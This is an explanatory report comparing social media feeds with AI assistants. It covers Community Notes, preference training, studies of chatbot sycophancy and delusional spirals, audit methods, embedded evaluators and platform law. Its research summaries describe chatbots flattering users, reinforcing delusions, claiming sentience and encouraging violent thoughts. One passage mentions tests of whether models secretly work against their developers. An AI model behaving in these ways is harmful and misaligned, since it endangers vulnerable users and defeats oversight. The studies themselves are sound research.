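In Twitter's own A/B tests, people who saw a community note on a tweet were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost it. An outside study, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025), followed 40,078 posts from 2023 and compared those that received a note with similar ones that did not. After a note appeared, a post gained 46.1% fewer reposts than it otherwise would have. Over the whole life of the post, the reduction was only 11.6%, because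 most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared.

Other estimates of the notes' effect vary. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) reports that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and doubled the odds that users would delete those posts. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) cites an analysis that found no significant effect on engagement after the worldwide launch. The usual explanation for weak results is that notes appear too late. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the research, reports that notes took an average of 24 hours to appear in one large sample.

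Most Community Notes never appear publicly. Miller and colleagues, who run the program, report that raters find 10.4% of human-written notes helpful and 9.0% unhelpful, even after excluding those few people rated. Raters don't agree enough about the rest to settle them either way. Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, which has helped raise the number of notes displayed each day by 86%. X's own AI writer now produces about half of them, but human raters still decide which notes the public sees.

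A note also seems to do little to change the person it corrects. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) tracked 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of their posts. On average, people posted as much as before and posted misleading content as often. The quarter of accounts that had been most misleading posted 10.2% more than expected. This is a preprint, and a language model judged which posts were misleading, so the result for that quarter needs confirmation.

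An audience therefore helps other readers more than it reforms authors. An assistant's user has no other readers to learn from.

### Moving the raters into training

A developer can partly make up for the missing audience before release by having many different people judge the same replies. Preference training already uses human judges, but it normally merges their choices into one score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that training can then turn a small difference in that score into a large difference in behaviour.

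Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A and 40% prefer reply B. The reward model gives A a lead of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4 points. If the model was equally likely to write either reply before training, and β, which sets the price of changing the model, is 0.1, then:

odds of A over B after training = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1 / 0.1) = 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

The assistant now gives reply A about 98% of the time, although two raters in five preferred the other one.

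A bridging reward would treat disagreement among raters differently than averaging does. Suppose the raters form two equal groups. Reply A pleases 95% of the first group and 45% of the second, while reply B pleases 65% of each. A has the higher average, 70% against 65%, but a developer who scored each reply by its approval in the less satisfied group would train the model towards B.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes a version of this for training models to write notes. A reward model would predict how different kinds of people would rate a new note, and the Community Notes formula would turn those predictions into a quality score. This would get around the problem of unique replies, because the software could score a text that nobody had rated. But the score would be only as good as the predictions, and the method would need many texts that different kinds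 of people had all rated.

A dataset from Meta researchers could supply some of this for assistants. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes 233,319 comparisons of replies, made by people in five countries, including more than 2,500 sets of replies that at least ten people judged. The researchers also asked 15,000 people to choose among replies reflecting different values, and preferences varied widely. The English replies of 21 leading models leaned towards secular and individualist values and matched only 41% of those preferences. If a developer shows raters four replies from one of these models, all four may share the same outlook. Raters who want something else then have no way to say so, and adding more raters can't solve this. Asking the model to write four replies with diverse values produced a much wider choice.

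People can also vote on rules, which avoids the problem of unique replies because everyone can judge the same rule. Anthropic tried this in 2023, in a project described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024). About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for an AI's behaviour and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers rewrote the most widely supported ones as a constitution and trained a model on it. But *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet tested how closely such a model follows each principle.

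For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries read prompts on contested subjects and ranked the four replies to each prompt. A reasoning model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. In response, OpenAI made some changes to the Model Spec and rejected or postponed others. However, OpenAI chose the prompts itself, required participants to read English, and did not ask them whether its final wording matched what they meant.

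Rankings also don't show why somebody prefers a reply. In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released about 15,000 criteria that participants had rated or written. For a question about universal basic income, for instance, participants wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. The researchers tested the criteria on new replies with 982 people, some of whom had not taken part before. People preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria just over 60% of the time, which is better than chance but too weak to replace human judges. The shorter version of the dataset keeps the compatible criteria with the highest average ratings, so it tends to reflect participants' dominant views. A bridging method would instead look for criteria that opposing groups both support.

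Even a well-chosen rule affects users only if the model follows it. In OpenAI's own tests, compliance with the Model Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that models should adapt to each person instead of looking for common ground, because training on averages serves a user whose preferences match nobody's. Personalization makes sense for tone or length. For contested facts, it would remove the protection that bridging offers, because the model would learn to satisfy only the person whose views it should sometimes challenge.

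Raters can spot flattery more easily than users can, because someone reading a reply to a stranger's business plan has no stake in the plan. But a rater who judges a single reply would not notice that the same user had come back every night for two months and stopped mentioning friends.

### Dependence, delusion and missed crises

Someone who posts online that aircraft are stealing their thoughts will probably hear from people who disagree, and perhaps from a worried relative. If they tell an assistant instead and it agrees, that agreement becomes part of the text the assistant reads before its next reply. The user may add new details, the assistant may explain how they fit together, and the belief can become more elaborate with nobody outside the conversation to question it. Belli compares this to the "rabbit holes" of social media, in which recommendations lead people towards increasingly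 harmful posts. He blames this escalation partly on sycophancy but does not measure how often it happens.

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the share of users who showed signs of serious distress in their ChatGPT conversations in a given week. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted the first two estimates into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

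| What the conversations contained | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The third number of people follows from the same total. The categories overlap, so nobody should add them together.

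These figures estimate how many users may be in distress, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. Some users were presumably ill or suicidal before they opened the app, and some may have found it helpful. The estimates may also include many false alarms. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one in 2,000 people who showed no signs of psychosis or mania, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in method could change the numbers considerably. Even the clinicians who assessed ChatGPT's replies for the company agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

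OpenAI's tests give some idea of how often its models missed a crisis or handled one badly. The company collected more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each of three problems and used software to grade the replies against OpenAI's own standards.

| Type of conversation | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
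| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the failure rate in ordinary use would be much lower. The improvement is large, but a version already in public use had fallen short on most of the hardest conversations about psychosis and mania. On a social media platform, a friend who saw a worrying post could call the person. In a private chat, the company's software may be the only thing able to detect the warning signs, and no one else will find out if it fails.

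In January 2026, Anthropic reported using software to check about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might be weakening the user's grasp of reality, for example by confirming a belief in persecution. The software found severe cases in roughly one conversation in 1,300. Users gave a thumbs up to potentially harmful conversations more often than to others, which is one reason a company can't rely on users to report this kind of harm.

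Anthropic's figure counts conversations and OpenAI's figures count people, so comparing them can't show which assistant is safer. Each company defined the problem, built the software that detected it and decided what to publish.

### When it helps to have no audience

An audience can also make people behave worse. On a platform, people admit mistakes in front of supporters and opponents, and being corrected there can be humiliating. Chuai, Renault and colleagues cite a field experiment on X in which researchers publicly corrected people who had shared false political news. Those people then reposted lower-quality, more partisan and more toxic material. A private conversation removes the audience and the temptation to perform for it.

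The best evidence that this can help comes from an experiment that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024. More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation, responding to the evidence each person had given. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, compared with a control group that talked to the model about something else, and the effect had not faded two months later.

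It is unclear how much of this was due to privacy, since the researchers did not compare private conversations with public ones. The model could also answer each person's arguments at length, which a short note under a post can't do. And the researchers had told it to argue against the conspiracy theory. Someone who asks an assistant to help prove one may get a very different conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political persuasion suggest that models can change minds with inaccurate claims too.

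Letting other people see these exchanges would also cause problems. People ask assistants about illnesses, debts and marriages partly because nobody they know is listening. Geist warns that requiring companies to look for dangerous conversations would mean monitoring everyone's private exchanges. Users can instead choose to show a conversation to a friend or a doctor, but someone who has come to trust the assistant more than the people around them is unlikely to do so.

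## How can outsiders study private conversations?

In November 2026 Belli argued that privacy makes assistants much harder to audit than feeds, since researchers may have to ask users to donate their chats. This is true of past conversations, but researchers can also start new ones, and in that respect assistants are easier to study than feeds.

### How researchers study feeds

Researchers can open their own accounts on a platform and record what the feed shows them. In older studies, these accounts usually followed a fixed script or didn't react to posts. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had a language model play the users instead. In the weeks after the 2024 US election, they ran 1,120 accounts on X, based on 14 characters with set backgrounds and political views, and recorded more than 200,000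 views of posts. X's ranked feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning material than its chronological feed, and it showed right-leaning characters less left-leaning material.

Because 80 accounts played each character, the researchers could vary the age, gender or location given to X without changing the character's instructions. These changes made little difference on average, but they affected some characters, in different directions. A study of real users can't easily isolate the effect of these details, because 25-year-olds and 55-year-olds also behave differently. The method's weakness is that a language model playing a conservative voter may not scroll the way a real one does.

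Browser extensions solve that problem by recording or reordering the feeds of real people, as in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, but they miss what people see in phone apps. People can also donate the records a platform keeps about them. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used YouTube watch histories, searches and ChatGPT logs donated by 212 people in India. A watch history shows the videos people chose, but not the recommendations they ignored.

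A company can change the ranking for thousands of users and measure what happens, as Meta did with academics in 2020. Morosini and colleagues say such experiments give the strongest evidence of cause and effect, but the company must be willing to run them. Belli lists several cases in which companies withdrew access. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertisements in 2021. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring Facebook and Instagram, in 2024.

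The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some platform data. According to *Puppets or partners?* (2026), the rule on public data has applied since 2023, but the EU adopted the procedure for non-public data only in July 2025 and opened a portal for requests that October. The paper cites evidence that platforms delay or refuse requests for public data. Researchers who want non-public data have to specify what they need without knowing what the platform holds.

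Researchers with approved access can still get incomplete data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compares what users see with what researchers can retrieve. It recommends that platforms give researchers access to every public post, including posts from small accounts and posts they later remove, and stop imposing request limits and delays that make approved projects unworkable.

### Asking the same question thousands of times

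None of these methods lets an outsider rerun a past feed. The posts X showed someone last Tuesday depended on that person's history and on which posts were available at the time, so a researcher can't find out what would have appeared if the person had skipped one video.

Researchers can ask an assistant the same question thousands of times, then change one detail, such as the user's age, and ask again. They can automate this because developers sell access to their models through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests.

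Repetition makes it possible to measure rare faults. If each reply has a probability p of containing a fault, then:

chance of seeing no fault in n replies = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault occurs in one reply in a thousand, a researcher who reads 3,000 replies has only a 5% chance of not seeing it. A researcher who doesn't see it can therefore be fairly confident that it is rarer than one in a thousand.

This confidence applies only to the question the researcher asked. An auditor who never posed as a susceptible user could have asked Williams and colleagues' model thousands of questions without finding that it encouraged harmful habits.

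### The API is not the product

Most people use an assistant through a website or an app, where the company adds a system prompt, memory and sometimes a router. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference this makes in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026, they put the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and through the chat websites. On average, the models scored 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The models' rankings on each test only partly matched between the two, with an average correlation of 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order.

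In some cases, the better of two models through the API was the worse one on the website:

| Test | Model | Score through the API | Score on the chat website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| Social bias | GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Common-sense reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 88.3% |
| Common-sense reasoning | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3% | 89.0% |

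The largest gap was on a test of sycophancy. The researchers used posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and paired each post with a version that reversed the moral positions. They counted a model as sycophantic if it took the writer's side both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this 28.4 percentage points more often on the website than through the API, so testing only the API would have greatly understated how sycophantic it was on the website.

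Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the websites' behaviour through the API. For five models they added system prompts published online, but the average gap in either direction fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing settings such as temperature didn't help either. The researchers had turned off memory and, where possible, web search, so those features are unlikely to explain the gap. The websites may have used a different version of the model, which outsiders can't check. An ordinary user's assistant could differ even more from the API, because it may remember earlier conversations.

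Testing the website itself is slow. To avoid overloading the companies' systems, Wang and colleagues asked at most 150 questions every three hours, so 3,000 replies would take 60 hours. The companies' terms of service may also forbid automated use. Appel suggests adopting a safe harbour, an idea from social media research that protects legitimate researchers from legal action. She also recommends that companies give researchers lasting API access and permission to publish.

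### Simulating a long conversation

Single questions can't show how an assistant responds as a user becomes more distressed, so some researchers have another model play the user. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) used the model Kimi K2 to play people who were drawn to conspiracy theories or pseudoscience, or who showed signs of mania. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, testing 14 scenarios with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both on ChatGPT's website and through the API. On the website, research assistants copied every message across by hand. Two research assistants graded the replies for behaviour such as flattery, reinforcing delusions or suggesting outside help.

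GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, but GPT-5 did somewhat worse on the website, so researchers can't simply adjust all API results up or down. On the website, GPT-4o still showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, but GPT-5 flattered the user almost once per turn.

Both models suggested outside help about equally often on the website, but GPT-4o did so most often around the fourth turn, while GPT-5 did so more and more often towards the end. An average over the whole conversation would hide this difference, which could be important for someone whose condition is getting worse.

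Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 API results with those from an August test that used the same scenarios. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October the proportions were roughly reversed, although the model's name in the API was the same. The name ended in "latest", so researchers could expect some change, but they couldn't tell from the name how large it was. Because a model can change this much under the same name, test results can be out of date before they are published.

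The results have other limits. The graders agreed with each other only moderately, and the simulated user was not modelled on real conversations. In one exchange, the simulated user claimed to be in an ambulance and then at a hospital while continuing to type, and ChatGPT went along with this. Real conversations can last far longer than 20 turns, and the researchers could not test the effect of memory.

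### Collecting real conversations

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are public collections of roughly a million real conversations each, which anyone can reanalyse. The people in these collections chose to use an unusual interface, so the samples lean towards technical users, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026). WildChat also consists of single sessions from anonymous people, so it can't show how someone's use changed over months.

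Outsiders can study conversations that users donate. ChatGPT lets users download their past conversations, and European data protection law gives people a right to such a copy. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people requested their histories and donated them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) used data from the same project to study ChatGPT's memory, and found that participants had initiated only 4.1% of the stored memories, while ChatGPT had saved the rest automatically. Researchers could not have learned this by questioning a model through the API.

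Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In each country, 55% to 64% of conversations were about personal matters, and coursework was about as common as work. Because the researchers had the text, they could also find uses that don't show up in OpenAI's broad categories, such as religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan.

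Researchers can also use donations to study how severe cases develop. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 19 people who had reportedly suffered psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages, or more than 20,000 per person, about 500 times as many as in one of Kirgis and colleagues' simulated conversations. Software labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as delusional and 21.2% of the chatbot's messages as misrepresenting it as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. Conversations tended to continue much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship.

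These percentages describe 19 people chosen because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often assistants harm users in general. The study also can't show whether affection prolonged the conversations or grew out of long ones.

Even larger donation studies depend on who agrees to take part. In the study that supplied data for *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 eligible people (27%) completed the study and donated their ChatGPT history. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who donated their Character.AI chats with participants who did not. Donors were more likely to be single, to confide in the chatbot and to have used it for a long time, but people who used it more intensively or felt better were less likely to donate. The researchers could adjust for these differences only because they had also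 surveyed non-donors.

Companies can study conversations on their own services without recruiting volunteers. Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, identifies topics across Claude conversations and reports general patterns. In a 2025 study of usage on a service with about 700 million weekly users, OpenAI found that around 70% of consumer use was unrelated to work. Companies have also published estimates of how many users show signs of distress. But the companies choose the questions and release only aggregate results, so outsiders can't check how conversations were labeled or measure something else.

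### What the embedded evaluators will see

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes OpenAI's earlier use of outside testers, mainly to check its claims about critical capabilities and safeguards. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic promised evaluators access similar to an employee's, including watching training, talking to staff and examining how models are built and deployed. Anthropic's first evaluator is Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, which has a business partnership with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that firms with significant commercial ties to a lab should not do this work.

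OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, allow the evaluators to see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and to talk to researchers and engineers. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

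OpenAI says the first assessments will focus on models during training and internal use. Apollo Research, one of the four organisations, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. This work is important, but it is unlikely to show whether ChatGPT makes its users dependent. The same kind of access could help answer that question, because an evaluator who can inspect training data and interview staff could find out whether return visits influence what a model learns or which version OpenAI releases.

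The public will benefit only if evaluators can publish what they find. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication, although their leaders had promised editorial independence. Anthropic said that its previous evaluators could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it removed only confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions.

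Outsiders with access also can't be sure that a test will predict real use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research said it is very difficult to learn much from such tests beyond the settings in which researchers ran them.

### Access without exposing users

The conversations most useful to researchers could also do users the most harm if they leaked. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella considered publishing the conversations donated to them, as WildChat's creators had published theirs, but decided against it. Several years of someone's conversations may mention an illness, a workplace and a divorce, which together can identify the person even without a name. The conversations may also contain details about relatives who never agreed to take part.

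One group of researchers studying donated conversations removed names and contact details on the donor's own computer before the upload. They published labels for each conversation, such as its topic and purpose, but not the text. Academics can apply to read some of the text if they promise not to identify anyone or pass it on.

Withholding the conversations protects donors but makes the labels harder to check. One of the researchers read a sample and found that only 35% of the conversations the software had labeled as users expressing themselves belonged in that category. Someone with only the published labels could repeat the calculations but couldn't find such errors.

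Other projects have made different compromises to protect privacy. The Character.AI donors could review their chats and delete sensitive passages before sharing them. For some of Moore and colleagues' participants, a non-profit support organisation removed identifying details before the researchers saw the logs. *Bowling with ChatGPT* will delete its data within three years of the project's end. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of 36 students' ChatGPT histories, collected no information about the students beyond the chats, so it could not report which subjects they were studying.

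Researchers could also study conversations without taking them out of the company. Moore and colleagues published their labelling software and the 28 definitions it uses. A company could run that software on its users' conversations and release only the totals, so outsiders would decide what to count without reading anyone's chats. They would still have to trust that the company had used a fair sample, unless an embedded evaluator could check it.

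## Do laws written for platforms fit assistants?

How social media laws apply often depends on who wrote a post, how many people could see it and what kind of service carried it. With an assistant, the developer's model writes the text, usually only one person reads it, and the product may not fit any category lawmakers had in mind. These differences affect whom an injured user can sue and what a regulator can demand.

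### Section 230 and generated text

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. If a Facebook user falsely accuses a neighbour of theft, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Facebook. Courts have usually applied the same protection to a platform's decisions about which posts to remove and how to rank the rest.

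The protection doesn't cover a service's own content. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of that information. In a 2008 case about a roommate-matching site, the federal appeals court for the western states (the Ninth Circuit) asked whether the site had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful.

By that test, an assistant that invents a theft conviction for the neighbour looks like the source of the accusation, because no user or website supplied it. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch similarly suggested that Section 230 doesn't cover poems and polemics written by AI, because writing them goes beyond selecting content. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the provision, have also said that it doesn't protect generated text, but neither his remarks nor theirs bind a court.

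A developer could argue that its model learned from other people's writing and was responding to a user's request. This argument is more convincing when the accusation came from the user, as when someone pastes in a letter accusing a neighbour and asks for help with the spelling. If the assistant adds an accusation of its own, the developer has a much weaker claim to protection for that sentence.

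Feeds have been losing some of their protection too. In 2024 another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, held that TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "challenge" video to a child was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not block the family's suit. If other courts agree, the law will treat choosing a post more like writing one. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled, in litigation against social media companies, that Section 230 can protect companies from liability but not from being sued. Mike Masnick objects, in Techdirt's *section 230* archive, that the law's main benefit was to end baseless cases as early as possible.

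### Suing over the design

People suing social media companies have tried to get around Section 230 by blaming the product's design instead of users' posts. The Ninth Circuit accepted this approach in 2021, when it let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed. The parents blamed the filter for a fatal car crash, so their claim did not depend on what anybody had posted.

The 2026 trials tested the same approach before juries. In Los Angeles, a young woman blamed her mental health problems on features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, and in March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. The same month, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about children's safety on its platforms. Jury verdicts set no precedent for other courts, but they make similar suits more attractive.

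Plaintiffs suing AI companies have borrowed the design argument. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following a long romantic exchange with one of its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment. She did not rule on Section 230 because the company had not relied on it in its motion to dismiss. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review her reasoning.

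An assistant's design is hard to separate from what it writes. A lawyer can criticise endless scrolling without mentioning any post, but if a developer trains a model in a way that makes it too agreeable, the fault appears only in its replies. A reply that encourages a teenager to stop seeing friends could count as evidence of a defective product or as the harmful expression itself.

Several cases against OpenAI raise this problem. Kristie Carrier sued the company in June 2026 over the death of her daughter Alice. According to Global News' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, she alleges that ChatGPT first told Alice to seek help but later echoed her distrust of helplines. Carrier wants the court to order independent safety audits and "hard stops" in conversations about self-harm. No court had tested her allegations when the article appeared.

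Other plaintiffs are suing OpenAI in Florida over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that ChatGPT gave him only factual information and is not a product (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). One victim's widow has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company. After the plaintiffs amended their claims, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 25 November).

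State governments can avoid some of these questions by bringing consumer protection cases, because a court can decide whether a company misled its customers without deciding whether a chatbot is a product or who provided its replies. On 14 October, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes these suits as consumer protection cases.

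None of these rulings decides whether Section 230 covers text written by a model. The appeals court decisions concerned social media, while the Garcia ruling came from a trial judge and concerned other defences.

### Private conversations in Canada's bill

After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in early 2026, some Canadians suggested extending the proposed Online Harms Act to chatbots. The bill had lapsed in 2025, but the government planned to revive it.

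In March, Michael Geist argued on michaelgeist.ca that the bill was designed for a different problem. It covered services meant mainly for users to share content with each other. Its duties did not apply to private messages, meaning those sent to a limited number of people chosen by the sender. It also did not require companies to search for harmful content, with a narrow exception for child sexual abuse material. The Department of Justice had cited both limits in arguing that the bill complied with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Geist considered a chatbot conversation closer to a private message or a search query than to a post. He wanted a separate law requiring AI companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them.

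One reply to Geist is that a platform only carries a private message between two people, whereas an AI company supplies one side of the conversation. A company can test whether its chatbot encourages suicide with simulated users, without reading anyone's messages. But if the law requires a chatbot to respond when a real user mentions suicide, software has to examine what that user writes.

The government's new bill, C-34, introduced in June 2026, includes duties of both kinds. Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* sets out different rules for social media and chatbots:

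| Duty | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the risk from harmful content | Yes, by limiting users' exposure to it | Yes, by making the chatbot less likely to produce it |
| Protect children through design | Yes | Yes |
| Block access to two kinds of sexual content within 24 hours | Yes | No |
| Keep under-16s from having accounts | On some services, with exemptions | No |
| Interrupt a conversation in a crisis and refer the user to human help | No | Yes |
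| Reduce the risk of harmful behaviour, such as posing as a human or using manipulative engagement techniques | No | Yes |

This answers part of Geist's objection, because the government wrote separate duties for chatbots instead of treating their replies as posts. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, said chatbots were exempt from the age limit because, although they can be very damaging to children, they can also be useful in education (Karadeglija and Lee, 2026, *Ottawa Moves to Bar Kids Under 16 from Social Media, Regulate Chatbots*).

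The privacy problem remains. The government excludes private messaging because it wants to focus on services where content can spread publicly and quickly, but chatbot conversations don't spread that way either. Under a clause of the bill quoted by Western Standard, operators don't have to search their services proactively for harmful content, yet a chatbot can't immediately interrupt a suicidal user unless software recognises the danger.

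Geist (2026), in *Everything All At Once*, found the chatbot duties reasonable in themselves. He also welcomed the decision to make companies disclose when, if ever, they notify the police, rather than require them to notify. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that companies will probably take even a disclosure rule as encouragement to hand over private chats. This is plausible, since the new regulator would also issue guidelines on when to notify the police.

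Geist now objects mainly to which chatbots the bill covers. The bill applies to systems that are "capable" of simulating a sustained human-like relationship, which would include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, even when someone uses them only to write code. The government could exempt systems that serve only certain purposes, but it has left those purposes to be defined in later regulations.

The bill still has to pass both the House and the Senate. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reported that a House of Commons committee had planned at least 16 hours of hearings, starting in mid-November. On 5 December, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) reported that Miller had appeared before the committee to defend the bill.

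### When an assistant counts as a search engine

Britain and the European Union already have laws that reach some assistants, mainly because those assistants search the web.

Ofcom enforces the UK's Online Safety Act. According to its *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Act covers a chatbot that lets users share content with other people, searches more than one website or database, or can generate pornography. It does not cover a chatbot that does none of these. The Act treats AI-generated text that a user posts on social media the same as text the user wrote.

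These rules cover an assistant that looks up train times on several websites, but may not cover a companion app that a lonely teenager talks to every night. The Act's categories are based on how content reaches people, so they miss harm that comes from the conversation itself. In February 2026 the British government promised to close this gap, according to Malay Mail's *How the world is trying to protect children from harmful AI chatbots* (2026).

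The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot on the list of these services when the European Commission designated it a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. The Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors, elections, and users' physical and mental well-being.

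OpenAI will also have to undergo a yearly outside audit, keep a public archive of its advertisements, and give approved researchers access to data. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* adds that a service with a recommender system must offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling users. That rule makes sense when ChatGPT chooses among web pages, but its meaning is less clear for a reply that ChatGPT writes from its parameters and its memory of the user.

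People often use ChatGPT without searching the web, and the designation may not fully cover those conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. But the Act also makes companies assess "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could qualify as one. The Commission would probably have to establish that the chat function is covered before it could demand changes to how ChatGPT keeps people talking. The EU recently made a similar demand of TikTok, telling it to change a design the EU considered addictive, according to Gulf News' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*.

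Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* points out that the Commission looked at what ChatGPT does, not what OpenAI calls it, so any other assistant that searches the web and has enough European users could also qualify.

### Rules for feeds and rules for companions

American states have written separate laws for companion chatbots, and these differ from their laws on social media in what they try to change.

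| Law | What it covers | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act (2024) | Social media feeds | Parental consent before a minor gets a feed ranked using data about them; limits on overnight notifications |
| California's SB 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots | Telling users that they are talking to AI if they might think otherwise; a published protocol for suicidal users; keeping sexually explicit material from known minors; annual reports on crisis referrals |
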